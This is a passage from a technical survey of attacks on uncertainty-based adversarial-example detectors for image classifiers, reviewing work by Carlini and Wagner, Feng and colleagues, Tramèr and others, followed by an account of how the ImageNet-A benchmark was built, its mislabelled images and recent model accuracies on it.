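Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors, including the dropout score of Feinman and colleagues. To compute this score, they made 30 predictions for each image with dropout on and summed the variances of the class probabilities. On MNIST, the score detected 96% of the images from FGSM and another simple attack, with a false positive rate below 1%. It detected 75% of the images from their own attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, when that attack was not designed to evade the detector.

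That attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen target class $t$. It minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\big)$$

where $z_i$ are the logits of the altered image $x'$. The loss $\ell$ stops falling once the target class leads by $\kappa$. A binary search finds the constant $c$, which balances a small change against a successful one.

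To evade the detector, Carlini and Wagner first treated "detected" as an extra class, whose logit exceeded all the others whenever the variance was above the threshold. The detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced the attack's failure to a numerical mismatch. The variance is computed from probabilities, which range over several orders of magnitude, while logits usually range over only one, so no value of $c$ suited both. An evaluator who stopped here might have concluded that the detector was fairly robust.

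Their next version left the variance out. It fixed a set of dropout networks, each with different units switched off, and minimised the sum of their losses $\ell$. Once a network predicts the target class by the required margin, its loss stops contributing to the gradient, so the attack keeps working on the others. When all of them predict the target class, new dropout networks usually do too, and the variance stays low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

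The attack needed larger changes, though. The average Euclidean length of the change rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, which is close to what people can notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes remained imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken". They explain that fooling every dropout network is about as hard as fooling a network the attacker has never seen, which on CIFAR-10 requires a change roughly four times as large as usual. The larger changes also helped the attacker, since 90% of the MNIST images made with one dropout network also fooled another trained on different data.

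Feinman and colleagues' other score, the density of training images near the input's features, also failed. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the altered images had a higher density than their originals, even though the attack was not designed to evade the detector. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner added a penalty for low density to the attack and evaded the score with an average change of 3.81. They attacked the two scores separately, not the regression that combined them, so evading the combination might have required even larger changes.

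Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019), in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to improve on uniform dropout. For each image, their detector sets the probabilities of keeping different hidden units to minimize the resulting uncertainty. This should bring more clean images below the threshold, while attacked images stay above it because the network is unstable around them. They support this assumption with experiments but do not prove it. An attack that fools every random variant of the network removes the instability the method relies on.

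### Low uncertainty as an explicit constraint

In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) searched for the smallest change to an input that makes a model predict the wrong class with confidence above 0.95 and no more uncertainty than it had on the original. They attacked a Gaussian process classifier, a Bayesian model that puts a probability distribution over functions instead of network weights. Its uncertainty varies smoothly with the input, which makes the search easier than on a Bayesian neural network.

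The attack produced a misclassified example every time, although the confidence was often just below the target, at about 0.948. The limit on uncertainty barely increased the size of the change. For a classifier of handwritten 3s and 8s, the average change was 0.029 without the limit and 0.030 with it.

Grosse and colleagues then gave these examples to Bayesian neural networks that the attack had not used. The networks misclassified many of them with high confidence and low uncertainty. But when the images came from a Carlini–Wagner attack on an ordinary network, the Bayesian networks were usually uncertain about the ones they misclassified. A Bayesian substitute therefore seems to help an attacker who has no access to the defender's posterior. The tasks were very small, however, with two classes each and only 750 examples to train the Gaussian process.

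### Errors in earlier tests of Bayesian networks

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) re-examined the published code behind several claims that Bayesian neural networks resist attacks. They found errors in all of it, and the evidence for robustness disappeared when they corrected those errors.

In Smith and Gal's experiment on cats and dogs, the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale features, were mistakenly left in training mode, so they used the statistics of whichever images were in the batch. Because the code processed clean, noisy and attacked images separately, these statistics could reveal which group an image belonged to. The code also clipped the noisy images to values between 0 and 1, although their scale ran to 255. This made the noisy images nearly identical to one another, and the network had very low epistemic uncertainty about them. The detector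 was supposed to let noisy images pass, so this clipping made it look better than it was.

The third problem weakened the attack. A Bayesian network averages probabilities, but the attack software was designed for logits and applied a second softmax. This turns a prediction of (0.99, 0.01) into about (0.73, 0.27), so the attack follows the gradient of a distorted loss.

After these corrections, rejecting the most uncertain images no longer raised accuracy on the rest, and epistemic uncertainty was no better than total uncertainty. Smith and Gal's AUROCs for cats and dogs, including the apparent advantage of mutual information over predictive entropy, are therefore unreliable. Feng and colleagues used a different measure, so there are no corrected AUROCs. They also built a stronger attack, which began with the non-random version of the network and then lowered the uncertainty of the random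 version. This attack reduced accuracy to 2% and evaded the detector.

Carbone et al. (2020) and Bortolussi et al. (2022) reported that Bayesian networks kept almost all their accuracy under attack. Their code mistakenly averaged the gradients of separate models and applied the softmax twice. The logits were also so large that many gradients became zero. On MNIST, the reported accuracy under PGD was 97.0% for HMC, but Feng et al. measured 2.2% with a corrected attack. For a variational method, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 0.07%. Feng et al. don't dispute the papers' theory, which concerns networks with unlimited data.

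A third claim, by Zhang and others in 2021, relied on an attack that used one randomly chosen model at a time and a PGD step far larger than the permitted change. Feng and colleagues recommend catching such mistakes by checking that gradients don't vanish and by raising the permitted change until the attack succeeds. If it never succeeds, the attack is probably flawed.

### Four inference methods under attack

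Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks with four methods: HMC, MC dropout, mean-field variational inference and function-space variational inference. The function-space method compares distributions over the functions that the network can compute, and was the state of the art for uncertainty estimates among variational methods.

The tests used MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with perturbation limits of 0.3, 0.1 and 8/255 respectively. The attacker knew the model and could sample from its posterior. Each attack step used the gradient of the average prediction over 10 samples, and the final predictions used 100 samples.

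None of the methods stopped the attacks from changing the predicted labels. With HMC, accuracy on MNIST fell from 99.3% to 0.6% under PGD, compared with 1.1% for an ordinary network of the same design. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was between 4% and 5% with the other three methods, about the same as with an ordinary network.

To test detection, the researchers mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images and rejected those with the highest predictive entropy. They measured accuracy on the remaining images at every rejection rate from 0% to 99% and averaged the results. If the model classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked image incorrectly, accuracy starts at 50%. A perfect detector rejects the attacked images first, so accuracy reaches 100% once half the images have been rejected. A random detector leaves accuracy at 50% throughout, and the worst detector rejects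 all the clean images first.

Feng and colleagues give the ideal average as 87.5% and the minimum as 12.5%, which assumes that accuracy changes in a straight line. In fact, after a perfect detector has rejected a share $r$ of all the images, with $r$ up to one half, accuracy is $0.5/(1-r)$. The exact ideal is therefore

$$\int_0^{1/2}\frac{0.5}{1-r}\,dr + \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1+\ln 2}{2} \approx 0.85$$

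and the exact minimum is about 0.15. A result between 15% and 20% is thus nearly as bad as possible.

The attacks in the table are FGSM, PGD and a two-stage attack called PGD+. FGSM and PGD target only the label. PGD+ uses 40 steps to target the label and then 40 to lower the entropy, always within the same distance of the original image. All figures are average selective accuracy in per cent.

| Data and attack | HMC | MC dropout | Mean-field | Function-space |
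|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 86.7 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 88.5 |
| MNIST, PGD | 63.2 | 24.6 | 35.3 | 38.8 |
| MNIST, PGD+ | 60.2 | 27.3 | 20.3 | 17.5 |
| FashionMNIST, FGSM | 76.2 | 75.3 | 62.0 | 69.6 |
| FashionMNIST, PGD | 47.7 | 31.9 | 30.7 | 30.9 |
| FashionMNIST, PGD+ | 41.3 | 28.9 | 24.9 | 24.2 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | not run | 77.0 | 82.4 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | not run | 22.9 | 19.8 | 20.8 |
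| CIFAR-10, PGD+ | not run | 19.7 | 19.9 | 20.1 |

Although PGD didn't target uncertainty, it made the three approximate methods much worse than random. They were generally more certain about attacked images than about clean ones, and PGD+ usually widened the gap. The FGSM figures are high partly because the attack is weak. On MNIST, for example, the function-space network still classified 42% of the FGSM images correctly, which is why its average could exceed 85%.

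Feng and colleagues say that all four methods fail and come close to the minimum. This is accurate for the approximate methods but overstated for HMC, which stayed above 50% on MNIST even under PGD+. Its uncertainty therefore still carried some information about the attack, though much less than a usable detector needs.

### Is the approximation at fault?

Gal and Smith attributed the gap between real and idealized Bayesian networks mainly to approximate inference. HMC is the best available test of this explanation because it approximates the posterior most closely. If approximation were the whole problem, an HMC network should become uncertain when an attack changes its prediction. But on FashionMNIST, it detected PGD attacks slightly worse than random guessing, and it did even worse under PGD+.

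Approximating the posterior does seem to be part of the problem, because HMC did better than every other method under both PGD and PGD+. But its failure on FashionMNIST suggests that even accurate posterior sampling would not be enough. Weights that are plausible under the posterior need not disagree about every attacked image.

The result is harder to reconcile with Gal and Smith's own HMC experiment, in which an attack changed only 32% of the labels. They used artificial digits, a limit of 0.2 instead of 0.3, and one posterior sample for each gradient instead of ten. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

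The HMC network had only about 100,000 weights, and Feng and colleagues did not run HMC on CIFAR-10 because larger networks would have needed a supercomputer. They leave open whether larger HMC networks are robust. A finite chain can also miss modes of the posterior, so even on the small network, HMC may not have sampled every model whose predictions would have differed.

### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

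A mathematical result gives a broader reason to doubt claims of robust detection. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that any detector robust to changes of size $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size $\epsilon/2$. A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either correctly labels or rejects each altered image within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$.

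Given a possibly altered image $\hat x$, the classifier runs the detector and returns the label if the detector accepts. If the detector rejects, the classifier searches for any accepted image $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and returns that image's label.

Suppose the attacker moved the image by at most $\epsilon/2$. The search can't come up empty, because the original image $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. Whichever $x'$ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

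$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

The detector is robust up to $\epsilon$ and accepted $x'$, so its label for $x'$ must be correct. The same idea appears in error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

Conversely, a classifier robust up to $\epsilon/2$ gives a detector robust up to $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an input if the predicted label changes anywhere within $\epsilon/2$ of it. Detection is therefore easier than classification, but only by a factor of two in the size of the change to the input.

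The search makes the classifier impractical because, for a neural network, finding an accepted image is a non-convex optimisation problem that nobody can solve reliably. However, the search happens only at test time and needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data, rather than computation, seems to limit robust classifiers, since they can already resist attacks on all their CIFAR-10 training images but not on new ones. If so, an inefficient classifier with extraordinary robustness would be nearly as surprising as an efficient one. This argument is a judgement about current evidence and not part of the proof.

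Tramèr used the result to check 14 published detectors. A detector's robust accuracy is at least one minus the sum of its false positive rate, its rate of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate. For 12 of the 14, the reported rates implied a classifier much more robust than the best one known at the time. The rates for one CIFAR-10 detector implied a robust accuracy of 75%, when the best classifier had 30%. Feinman and colleagues' detector was also among the 12, with an implied robust accuracy of 43% compared with 36% for the best classifier. Most of these papers had tested only fixed attacks, so the most likely explanation is that stronger attacks would have defeated the detectors.

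Certified detectors, which come with mathematical guarantees, fit the theorem much better. One certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. The theorem doesn't show that a particular detector is wrong, and it doesn't cover attackers who ignore the detector. It also applies only to distance measures that obey the triangle inequality, and the usual measure for sticker-like patches on an image doesn't obey it.

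### Changing the uncertainty without changing the label

An attacker may change only the uncertainty score and leave the predicted label alone. Lowering the score lets a doubtful input pass without human inspection, which is all the attacker needs if the classifier already gets the photograph wrong. Raising the score on ordinary inputs can disable the system by sending reviewers more than they can inspect.

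Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, give a simple loss for each purpose. If $\hat y$ is the current prediction and $K$ the number of classes, the attacker minimises one of

$$-\ln p_{\hat y}(x+\delta) \qquad \text{or} \qquad -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k(x+\delta)$$

Minimising the expression on the left raises the model's confidence in its existing prediction, and minimising the one on the right makes the probabilities more equal. Neither requires the true label. A 2021 attack by Galil and El-Yaniv uses the true label to lower the confidence of correct predictions and raise that of wrong ones. It also requires the predicted class to stay the same, so a user who looks only at the labels would notice no change.

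Feng and colleagues attacked the network's uncertainty about images from unfamiliar classes. They gave a CIFAR-10 network equal numbers of CIFAR-10 images and photographs of house numbers, and altered only the house numbers. For the three approximate methods, average selective accuracy fell from about 80% to 15%, the lowest possible value. The networks assigned lower uncertainty to nearly all the altered house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images. HMC again did better in the equivalent test on MNIST, but at 47% it was still slightly worse than random.

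Mutual information from an ensemble is vulnerable to the same kind of attack. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) combined five separately trained networks with MC dropout and used a single gradient step to lower the mutual information. In the tests on small images, the attack changed each pixel value by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers measured detection only at false positive rates up to 1%, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. An ensemble trained on FashionMNIST scored 0.97 at detecting MNIST digits before the attack and 0.69 after it. Across all ten tests, the scores after the attack were between 0.50 and 0.70. In some tests the ensemble was already close to chance before the attack, so the low scores there show little about the attack.

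### Does adversarial training help?

Adversarial training, which creates attacked images during training and teaches the network to label them correctly, is the standard way to make a classifier more robust. Ledda and colleagues argue that it also protects uncertainty. In a two-class problem, suppose the true probability of a class is $z$ and an attacker can shift the model's probability by $\beta$. Under idealised assumptions, the loss is then lowest when the model predicts

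$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the model predicts 0.74 instead of 0.9, and its entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57. Ledda and colleagues conclude that an attacker must therefore lower the entropy by more to reach a given low value. But the model is also less certain about clean images, so the detector's threshold would have to rise too. Raising entropy on all images doesn't by itself help a detector distinguish adversarial images from clean ones.

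They measured, for 23 adversarially trained classifiers, the lowest and highest predictive entropy an attack could produce on each image. Excluding one model with unreliable gradients, the average gap between the two on CIFAR-10 was between 0.34 and 0.92, depending on the model, where the maximum possible entropy is 2.30. On ImageNet it was between 1.35 and 2.27, out of a maximum of 6.91. A model's robust accuracy, which measures how often its label stays correct under attack, was only a rough guide to the size of this gap. The CIFAR-10 model with the widest gap had a robust accuracy of 64%, while the one with the narrowest had 52%.

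In the 2025 version of their work, Ledda and colleagues also tested whether six of the CIFAR-10 models could detect images from ten unfamiliar classes. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.84 on unaltered images. After an attack with a limit of 8/255 lowered the entropy of the unfamiliar images, five models scored between 0.64 and 0.68 and one scored 0.35. On undefended models, even a small change can make unfamiliar images look more certain than any ordinary one, so adversarial training limits the damage, but it doesn't leave a strong detector. These tests covered only the entropy of single networks, because adversarially trained models with a principled measure of epistemic uncertainty are hard to find.

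Ordinary adversarial training did not protect Everett and colleagues' ensembles against the attack on mutual information, so the researchers added a penalty that trains the ensemble to raise its mutual information in proportion to the size of the attack. With this training, the score under attack was at least 0.84 in all eight tests on small images, and 0.53 and 0.75 in the two tests on larger ImageNet photographs. The training also lowered classification accuracy by 5% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on the ImageNet subset.

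The evidence for this remedy is weak because the test used the same one-step attack as the training. The CIFAR-10 ensemble detected attacked images of house numbers better than unaltered ones, with a score of 0.84 against 0.68. The attack had apparently raised the uncertainty it was meant to lower, which made it less effective than no attack. Everett and colleagues leave stronger, repeated-step attacks to future work, though these did the most damage in *Attacking Bayes*.

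Some researchers have applied adversarial training directly to Bayesian networks. Feng and colleagues point out that the method no longer approximates the original posterior when attacked images replace the training images. This matters less to a user who only wants a working detector, but the studies measured accuracy under attack, not whether uncertainty could reveal the attack. One of these methods, published by Wicker and others in 2021, was reported to reach 40% robust accuracy with HMC on FashionMNIST, but Feng and colleagues put the figure at about 6% once the attack code is fixed.

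## How ImageNet-A was built and why its images are hard

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A by filtering a very large number of photographs with two ResNet-50 networks. They chose ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network from 2015, because it was so widely used. Basart (2021), one of the dataset's creators, also calls its photographs "hard-negative examples" in the thesis *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*.

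### Choosing the classes and finding photographs

The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, some so alike that confusing them is hardly an error. Few people could tell a Norwich terrier from a Norfolk terrier, for example. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore picked 200 classes among which any confusion would be a glaring error, such as labelling a Persian cat "candle". They left out "iPod" because iPods had changed so much since 2012. They also left out rare classes ("snow leopard"), vague classes ("spiral"), classes that often appear in the background ("valley"), and classes that tend to overlap ("bee" and "honeycomb").

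The selection seems to have worked. According to *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), overlapping classes account for less than 0.8% of classifiers' errors on ImageNet-A, compared with up to 8.5% on ImageNet.

The photographs came from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo, and iNaturalist, a website where people post and identify wildlife. Users' labels and tags served as provisional class labels. ImageNet's test set was too small to use as the source, because the filter would have left some classes with no images.

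### The filter

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned one of the two ResNet-50s on the 200 classes. For the other, an ordinary ImageNet network, they used only the 200 relevant outputs. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph, by convention the four corners, the centre and their mirror images. They kept a photograph only if all twenty predictions were wrong, even though there were only 200 possible classes.

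They also removed any photograph for which either network gave the correct class $y$ a probability above 15%. Every remaining photograph $x$ thus satisfies

$$p_y^{(1)}(x) \le 0.15 \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_y^{(2)}(x) \le 0.15$$

This rule sets no minimum probability for the wrong class, so a photograph could pass with either low or high predictive entropy. The entropy is low if the network gives one wrong class a probability of 0.99. It is close to its maximum, $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$, if the network gives all 200 classes about 0.005 each, with a wrong one slightly ahead.

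Later work often wrongly describes the photographs as confident mistakes. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) states that the filter deleted images "misclassified with low confidence", which is nearly the opposite of the actual rule. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) states the rule correctly. Confidence varies widely in Li and colleagues' own examples, where a related network, ResNeXt-50, labelled a stingray "volcano" with a confidence of 0.88 and a garter snake "stone wall" with a confidence of 0.32.

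Some confusions, such as that between Persian cat and lynx, were far more common than others among the remaining photographs. To get a wider range of errors, Hendrycks and colleagues made a shortlist in which each confusion appeared at most 15 times. Graduate students then spent several months selecting 7,500 photographs from it by hand. They memorised the classes so that they could reject any picture containing objects from more than one class, and also rejected unclear pictures.

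The dragonfly class shows how severe the selection was. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 dragonfly photographs from iNaturalist, and 8,925 of them, or 11%, passed the filter. The shortlist had 1,452, with at most 15 for each wrong class, so it must cover at least 97 wrong classes. The students kept 80, about one in a thousand of the original photographs, though Hendrycks and colleagues say that hundreds more would have qualified. Accuracy on ImageNet-A therefore does not show how often a classifier fails on typical dragonfly photographs.

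### Wrong labels among the survivors

Selection by hand had another purpose. If a user has tagged a damselfly as a dragonfly, a classifier that correctly rejects "dragonfly" still counts as wrong, and the photograph passes the filter. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, expresses the effect as

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of images with wrong labels before filtering, $c$ is the share of the wrongly labelled images that survive, and $f$ is the share of all images that survive. For dragonflies, $f$ was 0.11. If 1% of the original labels were wrong and every wrongly labelled image survived, 9% of the surviving images would have wrong labels.

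Guo tested this on ImageNet's validation images, which other researchers have relabelled by hand. About 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% had wrong labels. When Guo applied ImageNet-A's filter to the validation images in ImageNet-A's 200 classes, 24.1% of the images that remained had wrong labels.

The finished ImageNet-A is cleaner than that. One annotator, who labelled a sample without seeing the official labels, found about 10% of those labels wrong (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%). This is no worse than ImageNet, so the students probably removed many of the bad labels. The estimate is rough, and other checks found fewer errors. Guo used two vision-language models as judges and got a figure of 4.0%, but the models missed most of the errors that the annotator found. Li and colleagues had volunteers go through the whole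 dataset to crop the objects, and they discarded only 127 photographs, including an "ambulance" picture with no ambulance in it. But those volunteers knew the official labels, which would have made a wrong one easier to accept.

### ImageNet-O uses the opposite rule

Hendrycks and colleagues built a companion set, ImageNet-O, to test whether a classifier can recognise that an object belongs to none of its classes. They started from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, and removed all images belonging to the usual 1,000. From the rest, they kept images that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those 1,000 classes with high confidence, and then selected clear ones by hand. For example, the 1,000 classes include triceratops but not Tyrannosaurus rex, so ImageNet-O can include images of the latter.

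| | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|
| True class | One of 200 ImageNet classes | Outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes |
| Source | iNaturalist, Flickr, DuckDuckGo | ImageNet-22K |
| ResNet-50's output | Wrong class, with at most 15% on the correct one | High confidence in a known class |
| Ideal response | The correct label | Low confidence |
| Number of images | 7,500 | 2,000 |

This difference matters for detectors because ImageNet-O consists of images that one particular score, ResNet-50's confidence, fails to flag. ResNet-50 mislabels the images in ImageNet-A, but its confidence on them may or may not be low.

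The original test of ImageNet-O mixed its 2,000 images with 10,000 ordinary validation images from 200 classes, so the chance level for the AUPR is 2,000/12,000, or 16.7%. ResNet-50's confidence gave an AUPR of 16.2%, slightly worse than chance. ImageNet-O also has a labelling problem. Guo cites a 2023 inspection by Bitterwolf and others that found an object from a known ImageNet class in 20% of its images.

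### The first measurements

The two networks in the filter get ImageNet-A wrong by design, so Hendrycks and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 from scratch. It classified 2.17% of the photographs correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually get 90% or more on normal ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes.

Most of the remedies tested in "Natural Adversarial Examples" made little difference. Of several ways to alter the training images, CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, helped most, raising ResNet-50's accuracy to 7.3%. Pretraining the network on about ten times as many labelled images raised it to 11.41%. Even a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on four fifths of ImageNet-A got less than 2% of the remaining fifth right. This suggests that the photographs share no simple feature that a network could learn to correct for.

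Changes to the network's design helped more. A ResNet with 152 layers reached 6.1%, and a version with redesigned internal blocks reached 22.4%. The highest accuracy in the 2021 edition of the paper was 28.2%, from DeiT-base, a vision transformer. Transformers divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them directly, while convolutional networks build up from small neighbourhoods. But DeiT was also trained on heavily altered images, using methods that included one that had raised ResNet-50's accuracy by about four points, so the design doesn't account for all of the improvement.

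Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 90%, but this estimate is for their graduate students, who know the classes well.

They also measured how far the photographs are from ordinary ImageNet images, using the Fréchet Inception distance. This method runs both sets of images through a fixed network, Inception, and compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the resulting features:

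$$\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\,(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\Big)$$

The distance between ImageNet-A and ImageNet's validation set is 50.40, compared with about 0.99 between ImageNet's validation and test sets. ImageNet-A's photographs are clearly different as a group, but the distance alone doesn't separate the possible reasons. For example, if the comparison used all 1,000 ImageNet classes, part of the distance would come from ImageNet-A having only 200.

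### Backgrounds and textures

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and described recurring mistakes. Networks often seemed to rely on things that accompany an object in the training data, associating snow with shovels, wood with nails, and feeders with hummingbirds. They also overgeneralised from simple visual patterns, for example by labelling thin radiating lines as a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders. Colour and texture misled them too. A network confidently labelled one picture "banana", but labelled it correctly after its colour was changed. In a video of an alligator swimming, the prediction changed between "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel" from one frame to the next.

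These observations by eye don't establish how much each cause contributes. Li and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the background. They had noticed that objects in ImageNet-A tend to be smaller and have more clutter around them than in ImageNet, and that they often appear in unusual places, such as a stingray on a beach. They applied Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions a prediction depends on, to ResNeXt-50's predictions for 100 randomly chosen photographs. The network classified 6 of the photographs correctly. For about 70% of the others, the highlighted region did not overlap the object.

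Their main experiment used Faster R-CNN, an object detector that proposes regions likely to contain an object and then classifies each region. The table gives the percentage accuracy on ImageNet-A of three networks, both on their own and as part of the detector. The first two networks had the same input size in both cases.

| Network | Alone | In the detector |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.91 | 10.23 |
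| ResNeXt-101 | 7.43 | 22.31 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09 | 45.74 |

The improvement fits the explanation that backgrounds mislead classifiers. But the detector was also trained with hand-drawn boxes around objects in about 110,000 ImageNet images, information that the plain classifiers lacked.

Cropping the objects by hand avoids this problem. With the volunteers' crops, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25.17%. Part of that gain is an artefact of the filter, which kept only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. Its accuracy on them could not fall, and almost any change to the input would make some of its answers correct. Networks that weren't used in the filter are a fairer test, and their accuracy also rose, from 5.85% to 34.80% for ResNeXt-101 and from 38.09% to 49.29% for EfficientNet-B7.

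### Small objects

Cropping removes the background, but resizing the crop to fit the network also enlarges the object. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues grouped the crops by size and ran ResNet-50 on each group at a resolution that kept the object about as large as it was before cropping. Accuracy was 16.94%, compared with 25.17% when the crops filled the usual input. Accuracy on the uncropped images was zero, so they attribute the first 17 points to removing the background and the other 8 to enlarging the object. Starting from zero probably inflates the background's share more than the object size's.

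Many of the objects are also small. In the same sorting, the object's longer side was at most a quarter of the image's width or height in 3,020 of the 7,373 crops (41%). Li and colleagues say that people can't recognise many of the tiniest objects either.

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, examined size and position with a zoom experiment. They resized each photograph to 36 scales, took nine crops at each scale, and counted the photograph as solvable if a network classified at least one of the 324 crops correctly. ResNet-50 could solve 66.68% of ImageNet-A by this measure, but ImageNet-A has only 200 classes, so guessing a different class each time would solve every photograph within 200 attempts. The result with the 36 most useful crops is more informative, because ResNet-50 solved 55.68% of the photographs, while 36 different guesses would solve only 18%. Even this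 is an upper limit, since the right crop for each photograph isn't known in advance.

The best place to zoom was usually the centre. When Taesiri and colleagues allowed crops at only one of the nine positions, the central position scored about 25 points higher on ImageNet-A than the worst one, compared with a gap of 1 to 5 points on most of the other datasets they examined. Enlarging each photograph and cropping its centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from almost zero to 14.58%, and that of ViT-B/32, a small vision transformer, from 9.64% to 24.69%. The objects in ImageNet-A are therefore often small but not generally off-centre. Taesiri and colleagues warn that a new model could improve its score by learning to zoom in on the middle, without getting better at recognising unusual objects.

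### What remains after cropping

Clutter and object size don't fully explain why the images are hard. Li and colleagues cropped photographs so that the object took up about as much of the picture as is normal for its class. They then made a further set, ImageNet-A-Plus, from 3,286 that ResNet-50 still misclassified. EfficientNet-B7 classified 36.33% of this set correctly, and the best network in the test reached 49.57%.

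Two trained people scored 79.5% and 76.7% on 600 of these pictures. Both were right about 384 and wrong about 47. They had qualified by scoring at least 90% on ordinary ImageNet images, a test that two other candidates failed. The gap between people and networks suggests that unusual poses, partly hidden objects and odd lighting also contribute to the difficulty. The networks did worse on the pictures the two people found hard, so some of the difficulty is common to people and networks.

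Clutter still affects some newer models. Jia and colleagues mapped the image regions that several vision-language models relied on. In cluttered ImageNet-A photographs, CLIP's maps were diffuse and poorly centred on the object, while the maps for SigLIP 2, a similar but more recent model, stayed closer to it.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Models trained on billions of images now classify most of ImageNet-A correctly. CLIP's ViT-L/14 version reached 71.28% in Taesiri and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues noted in 2021 that a very large EfficientNet with a lot of extra training data had already reached 83.7%. The low scores in the original work therefore reflected models trained on ImageNet alone or on moderately larger collections.

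Two kinds of test are common today. In a zero-shot test, the model compares the photograph with a text description of each class, without being trained on ImageNet's labels for the test. In a linear probe, researchers leave the model unchanged and train only a linear classifier on its features, using ordinary ImageNet images. The table gives percentage accuracies on ImageNet-A. The zero-shot figures come from *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduced the PE-core models, and the linear-probe figures come from *DINOv3* (2025).

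| Model | Zero-shot | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| PE-core, largest | 92.6 | 89.0 |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 90.5 | 84.6 |
| DINOv3, largest | no text input | 86.9 |
| DINOv2, largest | no text input | 81.7 |
| PE-core, smallest | 62.4 | not reported |
| SigLIP 2, smallest | 55.0 | not reported |

DINOv3 learned its features from images alone, with no captions or labels, so a high score does not require training on text.

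Model size still matters a lot. From the smallest to the largest PE-core model, accuracy rises by 7 points on ImageNet, from 78.4% to 85.4%, but by 30 points on ImageNet-A. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* found the same pattern across many classifiers. Those below 80% on ImageNet often scored close to zero on ImageNet-A, and above that level scores rose quickly. The larger PE-core models also receive images at higher resolution, which should help with small objects. Resolution is probably a minor factor for very large models, since the 18-billion-parameter EVA model improved only from 87.3% to 88.9% when its input grew from 224 to 336 pixels across.

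Researchers still use ImageNet-A in 2026, usually as one of several robustness tests. *TuringViT* (2026) reports clear gains on it over a mid-sized SigLIP 2 model, using about a tenth of the training data. *IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also includes it. Jia and colleagues compared 22 vision-language models and found that SigLIP 2 was the most robust overall, while versions of CLIP fine-tuned to resist attacks reached only 34.17% on ImageNet-A.

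The best models may have little room left to improve on ImageNet-A. If Guo's annotator is right that about 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that always named the true object would score roughly 90%, about where the best models are now. A model could score higher, because it has to choose among 200 classes and may settle on the official label when the true class is not on the list. But a difference of one or two points between leading models could easily come from wrong labels.

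Some of the recent gains may also come from models having seen ImageNet-A images, or similar ones, during training. Li and colleagues point out that training images from the web can come from the same sources as ImageNet-A, whose photographs were public before the dataset existed. PE-core's training data include 5.4 billion public images with captions. Nobody seems to have measured how much such overlap contributes to these scores.

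### Difficulty relative to one classifier

The photographs in ImageNet-A were selected to be hard for ResNet-50, which affects how other models rank on it. Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard in a similar way, using CLIP ViT-L/14 as the filter. It has 10,980 images from several sources, and CLIP misclassified every one in all 324 crops. Ranking models by accuracy gives almost opposite orders on the two sets.

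| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
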